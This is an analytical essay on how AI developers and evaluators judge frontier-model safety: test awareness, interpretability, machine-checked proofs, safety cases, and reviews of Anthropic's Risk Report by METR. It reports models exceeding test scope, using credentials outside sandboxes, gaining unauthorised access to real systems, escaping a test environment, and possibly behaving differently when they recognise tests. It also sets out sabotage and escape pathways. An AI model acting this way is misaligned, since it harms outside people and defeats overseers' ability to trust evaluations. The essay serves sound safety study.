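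Mythos 5 had also crossed boundaries in an outside test, in which AISI asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and left its internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. That is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 35%, and even 11% is far too high for a system with access to the open internet.

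The improvement from 39% to 3.1% may be partly due to Mythos 5.2 getting better at recognising tests, rather than behaving better. Anthropic found that the model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than the company's other recent models did.

### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be under test, weakens the evidence from a pass. Suppose that before any tests, a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is unsound. A sound model always passes. An unsound model passes 10% of the time if it doesn't recognise the test, and always passes if it does. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model is unsound after it passes is:

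P(unsound | pass) = P(pass | unsound) × P(unsound) / P(pass)

Suppose a developer thinks a model has a 10% chance of being unsound. A sound model always passes the test, while an unsound one passes 10% of the time, or always if it recognises the test. If unsound models never recognise tests, the chance that a model that passes is unsound is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.9), or 1.1%, so one pass removes most of the doubt. If they always recognise tests, the chance is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9), which is still 10%, and the developer has learned nothing because the model would have passed either way.

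The table also covers the cases in between, where an unsound model either recognises every test or recognises none.

| Chance that an unsound model recognises the tests | Chance it is unsound after one pass | After ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 1 in 90 billion |
| 10% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

If a model has even a 10% chance of recognizing the tests, no number of tests can bring the risk below 1.1%. That might be acceptable for a service with a threshold of 5%, but not for one with a threshold of one in a million.

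In AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), testers reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. But a model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would. Anthropic's own investigators found signs that the suspicion had affected a real choice in 43% of the model's audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how those choices changed. Without such an estimate, nobody can tell whether the measured rates of misbehaviour are too low or too high, or by how much.

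Tests could make a model look more dangerous than it is if it takes risks because it thinks that nothing around it is real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security exercises in which testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Claude gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. It might have been more careful if it had known that the systems were real. The incidents also show how easily a developer can miss failures in its own records. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the incidents but missed the fourth, which was in a set of transcripts that the search had left out. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

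Testers can make their tests harder to recognise, for example by replaying real conversations, as OpenAI did. This works well for common situations. But few real conversations give a model the chance to disable its monitoring or copy itself to another computer, so testers have to invent those situations, and a capable model may notice that they are unusual. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, as a limitation of its analysis, the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

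### Looking inside a model

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them many times before it produces each word. Interpretability researchers look for patterns in the activations that are associated with a particular idea, such as being tested. They can strengthen or suppress a pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

Anthropic used interpretability to get its 43% figure. As cheema explains, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the activations connect awareness of a test to a decision by the tested model. The figure therefore depends on the judge model's scoring as well as on the activations.

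Interpretability can add evidence when another behavioural test would add none. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is unsound, and that an unsound model would recognise and pass every test. However many tests the model passes, the estimate stays at 10%. If interpretability tools would raise an alarm about 80% of unsound models and 5% of sound ones, the absence of an alarm would lower the estimate to 2.3%.

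However, nobody knows the real values of the 80% and the 5%. To measure them, researchers need models they know are unsound. They can train a hidden fault into a model and see whether their tools find it, but a fault that arises by accident may look different inside the model. The tools also find only the patterns researchers know how to look for. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes interpretability's achievements at the time as limited.

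As of late 2026, these tools can catch some things that a model doesn't mention in its answers, but they can't show that it has no hidden aims. The most useful next step may be a fairly simple experiment in which researchers suppress the pattern for "this is a test", rerun the same tests and report how much more or less the model misbehaves. The results would help provide the estimate that Cheema asks for, as long as suppressing the pattern didn't disturb the model in other ways.

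### What a machine-checked proof establishes

A proof can cover every case, including those no tester would think to try. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10²² years. A proof that the program never crashes covers all of them.

To produce a machine-checked proof, programmers first state the property they want in a formal language. A person or an AI then writes the proof, and a small program checks that each step follows from the earlier ones, so people have to trust only the checker and not the proof's author.

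Proofs of this kind used to take a lot of labor. Researchers spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). In some cases Claude first fixed bugs it had found. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) gives the example of a library for RISC-V processors. The proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

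Within those limits, the result is as certain as any in engineering. But the proof doesn't cover larger inputs or programs that run several threads at once, and a program that never crashes may still give wrong answers.

People can specify the wrong property even for simple programs. Suppose a programmer wants to sort a list, and specifies that no item in the output may be smaller than the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Those two conditions are enough to specify sorting, but nobody has written an equally complete specification for "do not deceive the user".

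A proof also depends on assumptions about the machine that runs the program. In 2018 researchers revealed the Spectre attacks, which made common processors leak secrets from programs whose code had no mistakes.

The 123 libraries are ordinary software, which people wrote line by line. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers learned in training, and no one can tell what they do just by looking at them. Researchers can prove narrow facts about small neural networks, for instance that a slight change to an image won't alter the label the network gives it. Proving that a frontier model will never pursue a harmful aim would require a mathematical definition of a harmful aim and a way to analyse the whole model.

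### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to get guarantees without understanding everything inside the model. It uses two mathematical descriptions: a safety specification, which defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a world model, which describes how the AI's actions affect the world. A verifier then produces a proof that the AI's actions meet the specification, provided the world model is accurate. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm, since few real systems allow an absolute guarantee.

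For an AI that renews prescriptions for apixaban, the specification might require that no renewal raise the patient's yearly risk of a major bleed by more than an agreed amount. The world model would describe how dose, age, kidney function and other medicines affect that risk. The pharmacy would fill a renewal proposed by the AI only if the verifier could prove that it stayed within the limit, so the AI itself could be opaque or even unsound.

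In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue that proof is the only path to controlling AI that is far more capable than people. A superintelligent system might find a way round any safeguard that only seems strong, but it can't do what is mathematically impossible. Because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, people could let a powerful AI they don't trust search for the proof, then check it with a simple program they do trust. Tegmark and Omohundro also suggest using AI to turn what a neural network has learned into ordinary code that people can verify, and building chips that run only programs with the required proofs.

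Since 2023, AI has become much better at writing proofs, which is one part of this plan. Besides the 123 libraries, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 helped put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into machine-checkable form in 30 hours. A shortage of people who can write proofs is now much less of an obstacle. But progress in mathematics helps less with deciding what to prove about a patient or a power grid.

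Touzet and colleagues want provably safe AI for a more modest purpose. They found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for other risks. Current AI models can't provide such guarantees, so Touzet and colleagues call for research into systems that can. On this view, proof would cover a short list of the worst outcomes, and developers would still need tests for everything else.

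### When the specification is wrong

A proof covers only what someone specified, which is the main objection to relying on it. If the world model for apixaban left out an interacting drug, the verifier could work correctly and still approve a renewal that led to a bleed. As with the arguments Ord and colleagues studied, a proven limit of one in a billion means little if the world model is much more likely than that to be wrong.

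The history of aircraft accidents supports this objection. The aircraft industry verifies its software with fairly basic methods, mainly code reviews, automated code analysis and testing, and uses very little formal proof. Yet accidents in modern aircraft trace back to mistakes in the safety requirements, and none trace back to failed verification, so more proofs that the software met its requirements would not have prevented any of them.

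Bloomfield and Rushby divide the engineering of a critical system into eight steps, and by their count Guaranteed Safe AI covers only three.

| Step | Question for the engineers | Part of Guaranteed Safe AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Environment | What will the system interact with? | World model |
| 2. System requirements | What should it achieve? | None |
| 3. Hazard analysis | How could it cause harm? | None |
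| 4. Safety requirements | What limits must it respect? | Safety specification |
| 5. Requirements validation | Do those limits deal with every hazard? | None |
| 6. System specification | How will it work? | None |
| 7. Verification | Does it respect the limits? | Verifier |
| 8. Assurance case | Is all of this enough to justify using it? | None |

They acknowledge that the proposal may include the other steps implicitly. But they consider hazard analysis, requirements validation and the assurance case the most difficult and failure-prone steps, and want engineers to address each one explicitly.

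The aircraft record is weaker evidence about AI than it appears. Failures of verification haven't caused aircraft accidents, partly because engineers verify the software slowly, carefully and at great expense, and understand how it works. AI developers can't yet verify a learned model this way, so their systems may well fail at this step. In the sandbox tests, for example, Anthropic knew without a better definition of a sandbox that Mythos 5 shouldn't use credentials from outside it, but the model still did so in 39% of scenarios.

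Defenders of proof also argue that anyone who relies on an AI system makes assumptions about the world, and a formal world model at least puts them in writing, where outsiders can look for mistakes. Engineers can make the model cautious by assuming the worst wherever they are unsure. They can also monitor the system in use and switch to a simpler system when events depart from the model's predictions. And a useful proof doesn't require defining all of human welfare, since a limit on the dose of a drug or the pressure in a pipe is fairly easy to write down.

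These replies are convincing for proofs about narrow systems, but less so for proofs about a general-purpose model, whose users may ask it to do almost anything. Writing the requirements down also doesn't ensure that anyone will notice what is missing. Aircraft makers write down their requirements under close regulation, and the designers of the 737 MAX still missed a fatal hazard.

For now, proofs are probably most useful for the ordinary software around an AI model, such as the program that controls which files and networks it can reach. Developers can specify those limits precisely, and the limits hold whether or not the model recognises that it is being tested. But someone still has to choose the right limits. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 affected real people and organisations through internet access that the testers had deliberately switched on, so a proof that the sandbox worked as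 specified would not have prevented this.

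## Safety arguments and outside review

No operating record, test or proof can show by itself that a frontier model is safe, so developers have to combine them. Aircraft makers and nuclear operators do this in a safety case, which *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* describes as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) adds that the argument should be defensible, so its writers have to expect people to challenge it.

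### Claims, argument and evidence

For Utah's prescription pilot, the main claim might be that the AI can renew the listed medicines without a physician's approval and make fewer than one serious error in 10,000 renewals. Doctronic would break this into smaller claims, for example that no drug on the list needs regular blood tests, that the AI detects when a patient's health has changed, and that pharmacists catch most of the remaining errors. It would give evidence for each, such as the physicians' reviews. The argument is the explanation of why the smaller claims, if true, are enough to establish the main one.

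Once Doctronic had written all this down, a critic could challenge each claim separately. The claim about blood tests would fail immediately because Utah's officials wanted laboratory results for apixaban.

A safety case can also support a fairly strong conclusion with weak pieces of evidence. Suppose engineers think there is a 20% chance that a system has a dangerous fault, and each of three independent checks would find the fault half the time. If one check finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls to 11%. If all three find nothing, it falls to 3%. But suppose the checks share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and none of them can find the fault if it is false. The chance of a fault after three clean checks is then 5%. Reviewers should therefore look for assumptions that several pieces of evidence share.

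Bloomfield and Rushby call their version of the method Assurance 2.0. They ask the people writing a safety case to search for "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false or the argument for it might fail. The writers must answer each defeater or record it as a remaining doubt, then show that the remaining doubts are too small to change the decision. They must also ask how likely they would be to see the same evidence if the claim were false, which matters for any test that a model might recognise.

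People who already believe a system is safe tend to skip this search. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The Royal Air Force had a recent safety case for the Nimrod, but its authors had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. The official inquiry, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that they had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for over 30 years.

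### How Anthropic argued that the risk was low

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report contains one of the most detailed safety arguments that any AI developer has published. Its section on misalignment covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model called Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall. Anthropic considers the danger that a misaligned model with wide access inside an organisation could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions and make a later catastrophe more likely.

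Anthropic describes eight pathways to such harm. A model might deliberately do safety research badly, or sabotage particular projects. It might tamper with code or training data in a way that helps later misaligned models. It might escape the company's control, or keep running inside the company without permission. It might interfere with research at other AI companies or with decisions in major governments.

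For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic breaks down the expected harm roughly as follows:

expected harm = P(it exists) × harm if nobody stops it × P(nobody stops it)

The total is the sum over three kinds of misalignment. Pervasive misalignment would affect a model's behaviour across many tasks, while context-dependent misalignment would appear only in particular situations.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if nobody stops it | Chance that nobody stops it |
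|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since people have seen it | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with chance | Low |

To cover what the table leaves out, Anthropic also claims that its list of pathways is good enough and that there is little risk of somebody deliberately building misalignment into a model.

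Most of the ratings depend on the section's first claim, that Anthropic's models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". A model with such capabilities could deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to judge and control its behaviour, and then misbehave without leaving evidence that anyone would notice.

If that claim is false, much of the other evidence becomes less convincing. Anthropic argues that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, partly because nobody saw any in earlier models trained in similar ways or in its alignment tests of the new ones. That is reassuring only if somebody would have noticed such misalignment. The argument that staff would stop a misaligned model also depends on their noticing what it does. Anthropic expects such a model to need many attempts to do serious harm, some of which would happen where the company is watching, so staff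 would detect at least one and respond.

The error would also affect two factors in the formula at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that Anthropic puts the chance of unknown pervasive misalignment at 1% and the chance that nobody would stop it at 40%, which multiply to 0.4%. If the models can hide what they do, the right figures might be 10% and 90%, which multiply to 9%, more than 20 times as high.

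Some of Anthropic's evidence is less exposed to this problem. When its researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave, the misbehaviour was easy to spot, although accidental misalignment might look different. Anthropic also argues that a model would have to get many difficult steps right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models aren't capable enough.

Anthropic rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", so the change looks more like a loss of confidence than the discovery of a new danger. A hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had made Anthropic less sure of what its own training experiments showed. The company also hadn't yet reviewed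 the transcripts of the AISI exercise in which Mythos 5 affected real people and organisations, which would have made "very low" hard to defend.

Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment. This may be a good way to catch mistakes, but a favourable review would be worthless if Claude were misaligned and able to hide it. The review therefore depends, like the rest of the argument, on the claim that Claude is not both.

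### The right rating on weak grounds

METR reviewed the misalignment section in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was low as of July, but thought this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

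A Japanese news article, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), gives a fuller account of METR's objections. The most serious objection, which concerns the central claim, is that Anthropic used a benchmark of covert capabilities to estimate how well its models could avoid internal monitoring. METR considered this a poor substitute for testing the monitoring itself. METR also pointed to an incident that seemed to show severe context-dependent misalignment, which Anthropic had argued was unlikely. It also wanted Anthropic to add a ninth pathway, in which AI undermines the company's own decisions about safety. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, these are defeaters for three separate claims.

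METR's reviewers had also read examples of worrying behaviour that Anthropic left out of the public version, and accounts of how the monitoring responded. After reading this material, they thought sabotage of safety research was more likely, and the monitoring weaker, than the public evidence suggested. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the withheld items and have a team attack the whole monitoring system to look for gaps.

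METR can accept the rating while rejecting much of the argument for it, because a conclusion can be right even when the argument for it is weak. If an inspector certifies a bridge for all traffic after looking only at its paint, the bridge will still hold if only cyclists use it, but a lorry driver can't rely on the certificate. Similarly, METR thinks the risk from Anthropic's models was low because the load was light, and it doubts that Anthropic has shown how strong the bridge is.

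The grounds for concluding that the risk is low determine how long that conclusion will hold. If the safeguards work, the risk may stay low for the next model, but if the case rests on the model not being capable enough to do much harm, each more capable model weakens it. Enoch's question about statistical evidence also applies here. Would Anthropic have reached a different answer if the risk had been high? If not, its answer gives people very little reason to believe that the risk is low, even though it is correct.

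A safety case that relies on limited capabilities is acceptable if the developer says so, measures those capabilities well and states the level at which the argument will stop working. Models may reach that level soon. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

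Earlier, in March, METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but found several of the supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In both reviews, METR agreed partly for reasons other than the quality of Anthropic's argument.

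The October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. By comparison, when the biosecurity group SecureBio reviewed Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, it received 110 pages of additional material and answers to more than 70 questions over two months.

### OpenAI's guidelines

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, sets out what a safety case for training should contain. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doesn't claim that OpenAI has reached that standard. The company believes developers should have to write structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. It expects difficulty making these documents as rigorous as those for aircraft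 or nuclear plants, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

Most safety cases concern a product that people are about to use. OpenAI starts earlier because an AI agent can do harm while its developer is still training or testing it. The security exercises that reached the open internet showed this.

A Chinese news article, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes OpenAI's procedure. The training team writes the safety case, and someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissent report. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can stop the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time, training pauses automatically. If someone finds a problem that may invalidate the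 safety case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI should have a plan ready to pause every affected run.

The dissent report is a practical way to search for defeaters, and one might have helped with the Nimrod safety case. The vetoes also help. Suppose three leaders judge independently, and each would miss 30% of dangerous runs and wrongly stop 10% of sound ones. Only 2.7% of dangerous runs would get past all three, but 27% of sound runs would be stopped. In practice, leaders who read the same document will often make the same mistake, and all of them work for a company that wants the training to continue. OpenAI also wants auditors to have enough access to check the claims. The company was still putting its guidelines into practice when they came out.

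### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, office space and roughly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or, in most cases, details of the models' architecture. 春夏冬 reports that the METR staff may publish their analysis without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can still make them remove certain kinds of confidential information, and it makes the final decision about what belongs in those categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thought a removal was justified and how much access it actually had.

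Anthropic compares this arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same.

Earlier reviewers had less freedom. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review of the misalignment section or removed any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions before publication.

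For the November assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people inside the company for eleven weeks, and they interviewed about fifteen staff. Anthropic then made large cuts to the assessment, removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. The company said its aim was to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster.

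That is a legitimate reason, since a published shortcut could speed up the whole industry. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed the important evidence it wasn't allowed to discuss. But readers can't check whether METR interpreted the missing evidence correctly. METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure what to make of it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all, and suggested that Congress ask for the full version.

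In September, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explained why such cuts matter. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity, argues that outside scientists should have to trust evaluators not to lie, but shouldn't have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. Publishing the evidence also lets other people tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly. The November assessment fell well short of that standard, by Anthropic's choice rather than METR's.

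Cotra also doubts that anyone is ready to "verify" a safety case for the risk of losing control of AI. She thinks companies' claims are still too vague to prove or disprove, so investigators should spend their time producing new evidence. That criticism is fair for a word like "low", but a written argument can help investigators decide what evidence to look for, as METR's objection to the covert-capabilities benchmark did.

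### Whether METR can be a real check

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR from reviewing Anthropic. METR has about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands. Unlike a bank examiner, it also has no legal power, so Anthropic could ask METR's staff to leave.

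Gyges also questions METR's finances. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but it accepts free use of the company's models, which would otherwise be expensive. It also received $10 million from a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, which gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

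METR's published work is some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. It called Anthropic's report far from adequate when Anthropic could have vetoed the review. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was low, but concluded that the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Any bias from METR's ties to Anthropic would be towards praise, so its criticisms are easier to believe than its agreement. The ties therefore matter most for METR's view that the risk is low, which is the finding companies are most likely to quote.

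Readers of METR's published reviews also can't see what METR chose not to publish. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, acknowledges that METR relies on good relations with the companies and left out some unflattering claims. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but its reliance on those relations creates the kind of pressure that Gyges describes.

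The objection about staffing is partly right. Six people with good access can investigate a few important questions thoroughly, as METR did in November, but they can't watch everything Anthropic does. The objection about authority is harder to answer. METR can tell the public that a model is dangerous, but it can't order Anthropic to stop using the model. Only a law could give METR access that Anthropic couldn't withdraw.

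Better funding would help with the rest. Anthropic defines an independent evaluator as one that owns no shares in the company it evaluates and doesn't depend on it for money or operations. It says a pooled fund or a government should eventually pay for this work, but neither option exists yet. Meanwhile, Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as another embedded evaluator and is paying for the work itself, so Accenture doesn't meet Anthropic's definition.

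## How both sides demand certainty

METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but it also thought the company was far from ruling out misalignment. People who want AI development to continue and people who want it to stop can each quote the half of that finding that supports them. Both sides also often demand that their opponents prove their case first. Whoever has the burden of proof loses when the evidence is inconclusive, as the evidence about catastrophic risk from AI has been so far.

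### Proof of danger before acting

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill meant to stop advanced AI models from causing disasters. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence of harm" of that kind. Newsom vetoed the bill, saying that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding strong evidence before acting can prevent anyone from collecting that evidence. Developers know the most about how their models fail, but they have reasons not to share it. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products,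 because the documents could lose them a lawsuit. Lawmakers who wait for proof of danger before requiring disclosure may therefore never see that proof.

Casper and colleagues therefore separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a rule that packets must list the ingredients is about process. Weak evidence can justify postponing a ban, but it makes rules that produce evidence more urgent. Casper and colleagues list 15 such rules, including registering frontier models with the government, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

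This is a convincing answer to people who oppose every new rule. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants to keep existing regulation until we understand what risks AI adds to those of other computer systems. But Casper and colleagues also criticise people who ask for much less. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors want a "high evidentiary standard" only for "highly committal policy", and they support a registry and incident reporting. Some of the 15 rules are also less harmless than registration. One would let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors, which could make some developers much easier to sue.

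### The tobacco comparison

Casper and colleagues ask readers to guess which of three quotations is about AI. The other two come from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and from Fred Singer, who argued in 1990 that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. The tobacco industry chose this approach in December 1953, when cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to call for more research instead of attacking the findings directly, according to Kayser-Bril (2026) in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped with its campaign, later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

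The comparison shows that people can use a reasonable-sounding demand to stall, but not that Lofgren was stalling, because someone with an honest doubt would use the same words. By 1965 researchers had followed many thousands of smokers and found far more lung cancer among them, so the tobacco industry was asking for more of a kind of evidence that already existed. There are no past cases of extinction caused by AI to study. A lawmaker who asked for evidence in 2024 was therefore more likely to be in real doubt than a tobacco executive in 1965, but that evidence might arrive too late.

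Casper and colleagues make a stronger point about conflicts of interest. The original article didn't mention that five of Bommasani's group had ties to AI companies. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded companies that regulation might affect. Readers should have known about these ties, which are a good reason to check the article's arguments more carefully but not to reject them.

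### Inferring safety from uncertainty

The economist Tyler Cowen has argued that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of AI, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press, and that "we should take the plunge". In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander objects that Cowen is reasoning from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine", which Alexander calls the safe-uncertainty fallacy.

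One defence is that none of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of farming has killed everyone, so the base rate is about zero. Alexander replies with a different base rate. By his count, a more intelligent species has followed an earlier human ancestor about a dozen times, and the older species died out each time. That history is debatable, but the reply works because the base rate depends on which past events AI is grouped with. Prosecutors had the same problem when they had to choose between data on smugglers and toll collectors.

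Another defence is that extinction must be unlikely because it is only one of many possible futures. But anyone can make it look less likely by dividing the other futures more finely. The last defence is to treat anything unproven as having zero probability. Alexander recalls that early in the coronavirus outbreak, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

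Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty, a probability of 50%, isn't much better. If only one of three outcomes can happen and we know nothing about them, they can't each have a probability of 50%. Alexander also doesn't answer Cowen's good point that disaster is easier to describe than success, so people tend to become gloomier the longer they discuss the future. That is a reason to lower an estimate of the risk, but not to zero.

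Some experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at zero. In November 2026 the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* published the answers of about 50 researchers it had asked for the probability that advanced AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of control, before 2050. Panagiotis Papapetrou of Stockholm University reportedly said zero, reasoning that nobody had clearly shown that AI systems can deliberately get round safeguards, hide their intentions or act in ways people can't control.

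Häggström (2026), in *Tre svar på frågan om matematiker*, finds two mistakes in Papapetrou's argument. One is factual, since OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face a few months earlier. The other is about probability, since a football team's chance of beating a stronger one on Monday isn't zero just because nobody has clearly shown that it can. The objection about probability is enough by itself. The factual one covers only part of Papapetrou's list, because getting past safeguards doesn't show that a model can hide its intentions.

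### Proof of safety before proceeding

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until two conditions hold. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full text and comments from individual signatories, who ask for quite different things.

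| Who is asking | What they want first | Could evidence short of proof be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| All signatories | "strong public buy-in", and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" | Yes |
| Stuart Russell, AI researcher | "adequate safety measures" | Yes |
| Jon Wolfsthal, former White House security official | Developers and their funders "know" that it "cannot escape human control" | Depends on what counts as knowing |
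| Yoshua Bengio | A way to design AI that is "fundamentally incapable of harming people" | No, if he means it literally |

Scientists can reach a consensus without proof, as they have about the dangers of smoking. But the joint text doesn't specify which scientists count, how many of them have to agree, or how safe superintelligence would have to be. One scientist might call it safe at a 5% risk of catastrophe and another only at one in a million.

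Because the condition is so vague, the signatories disagree about what they signed. Russell says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, describes it as an "unequivocal call for a global ban", and Bloomberg's headline, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), leaves out the conditions. The prohibition would work like the rule that a drug company must run trials before it sells a drug if developers could realistically meet the conditions, but would be a permanent ban if they couldn't.

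The institute's supporters also switch between proof and scientific agreement when they describe its poll. The poll found that 64% of Americans wanted no superhuman AI until it is "proven safe", but Hardin describes them as wanting to wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known advocates of a ban, can argue for one without demanding perfect safety. They think that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's understanding of AI, everyone will die. A person who put the risk at 98% would refuse to launch even under Bostrom's 97% cut-off. Yudkowsky and Soares do have to defend their confidence in disaster, and because their prediction assumes something like today's understanding of AI, a better understanding could change their conclusion.

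A few arguments on this side imply that no evidence could show an AI is safe. One is that a dangerous AI could arise in infinitely many ways, so closing off some of them can't make us safe. But infinitely many risks can add up to a small total risk. If the most likely has a chance of one in 1,000 and each of the others is half as likely as the one before, the total is one in 500. A stronger version is that somebody could build a dangerous AI on purpose. No proof about one company's model would prevent that, so this is mainly an argument for controlling who can build such systems.

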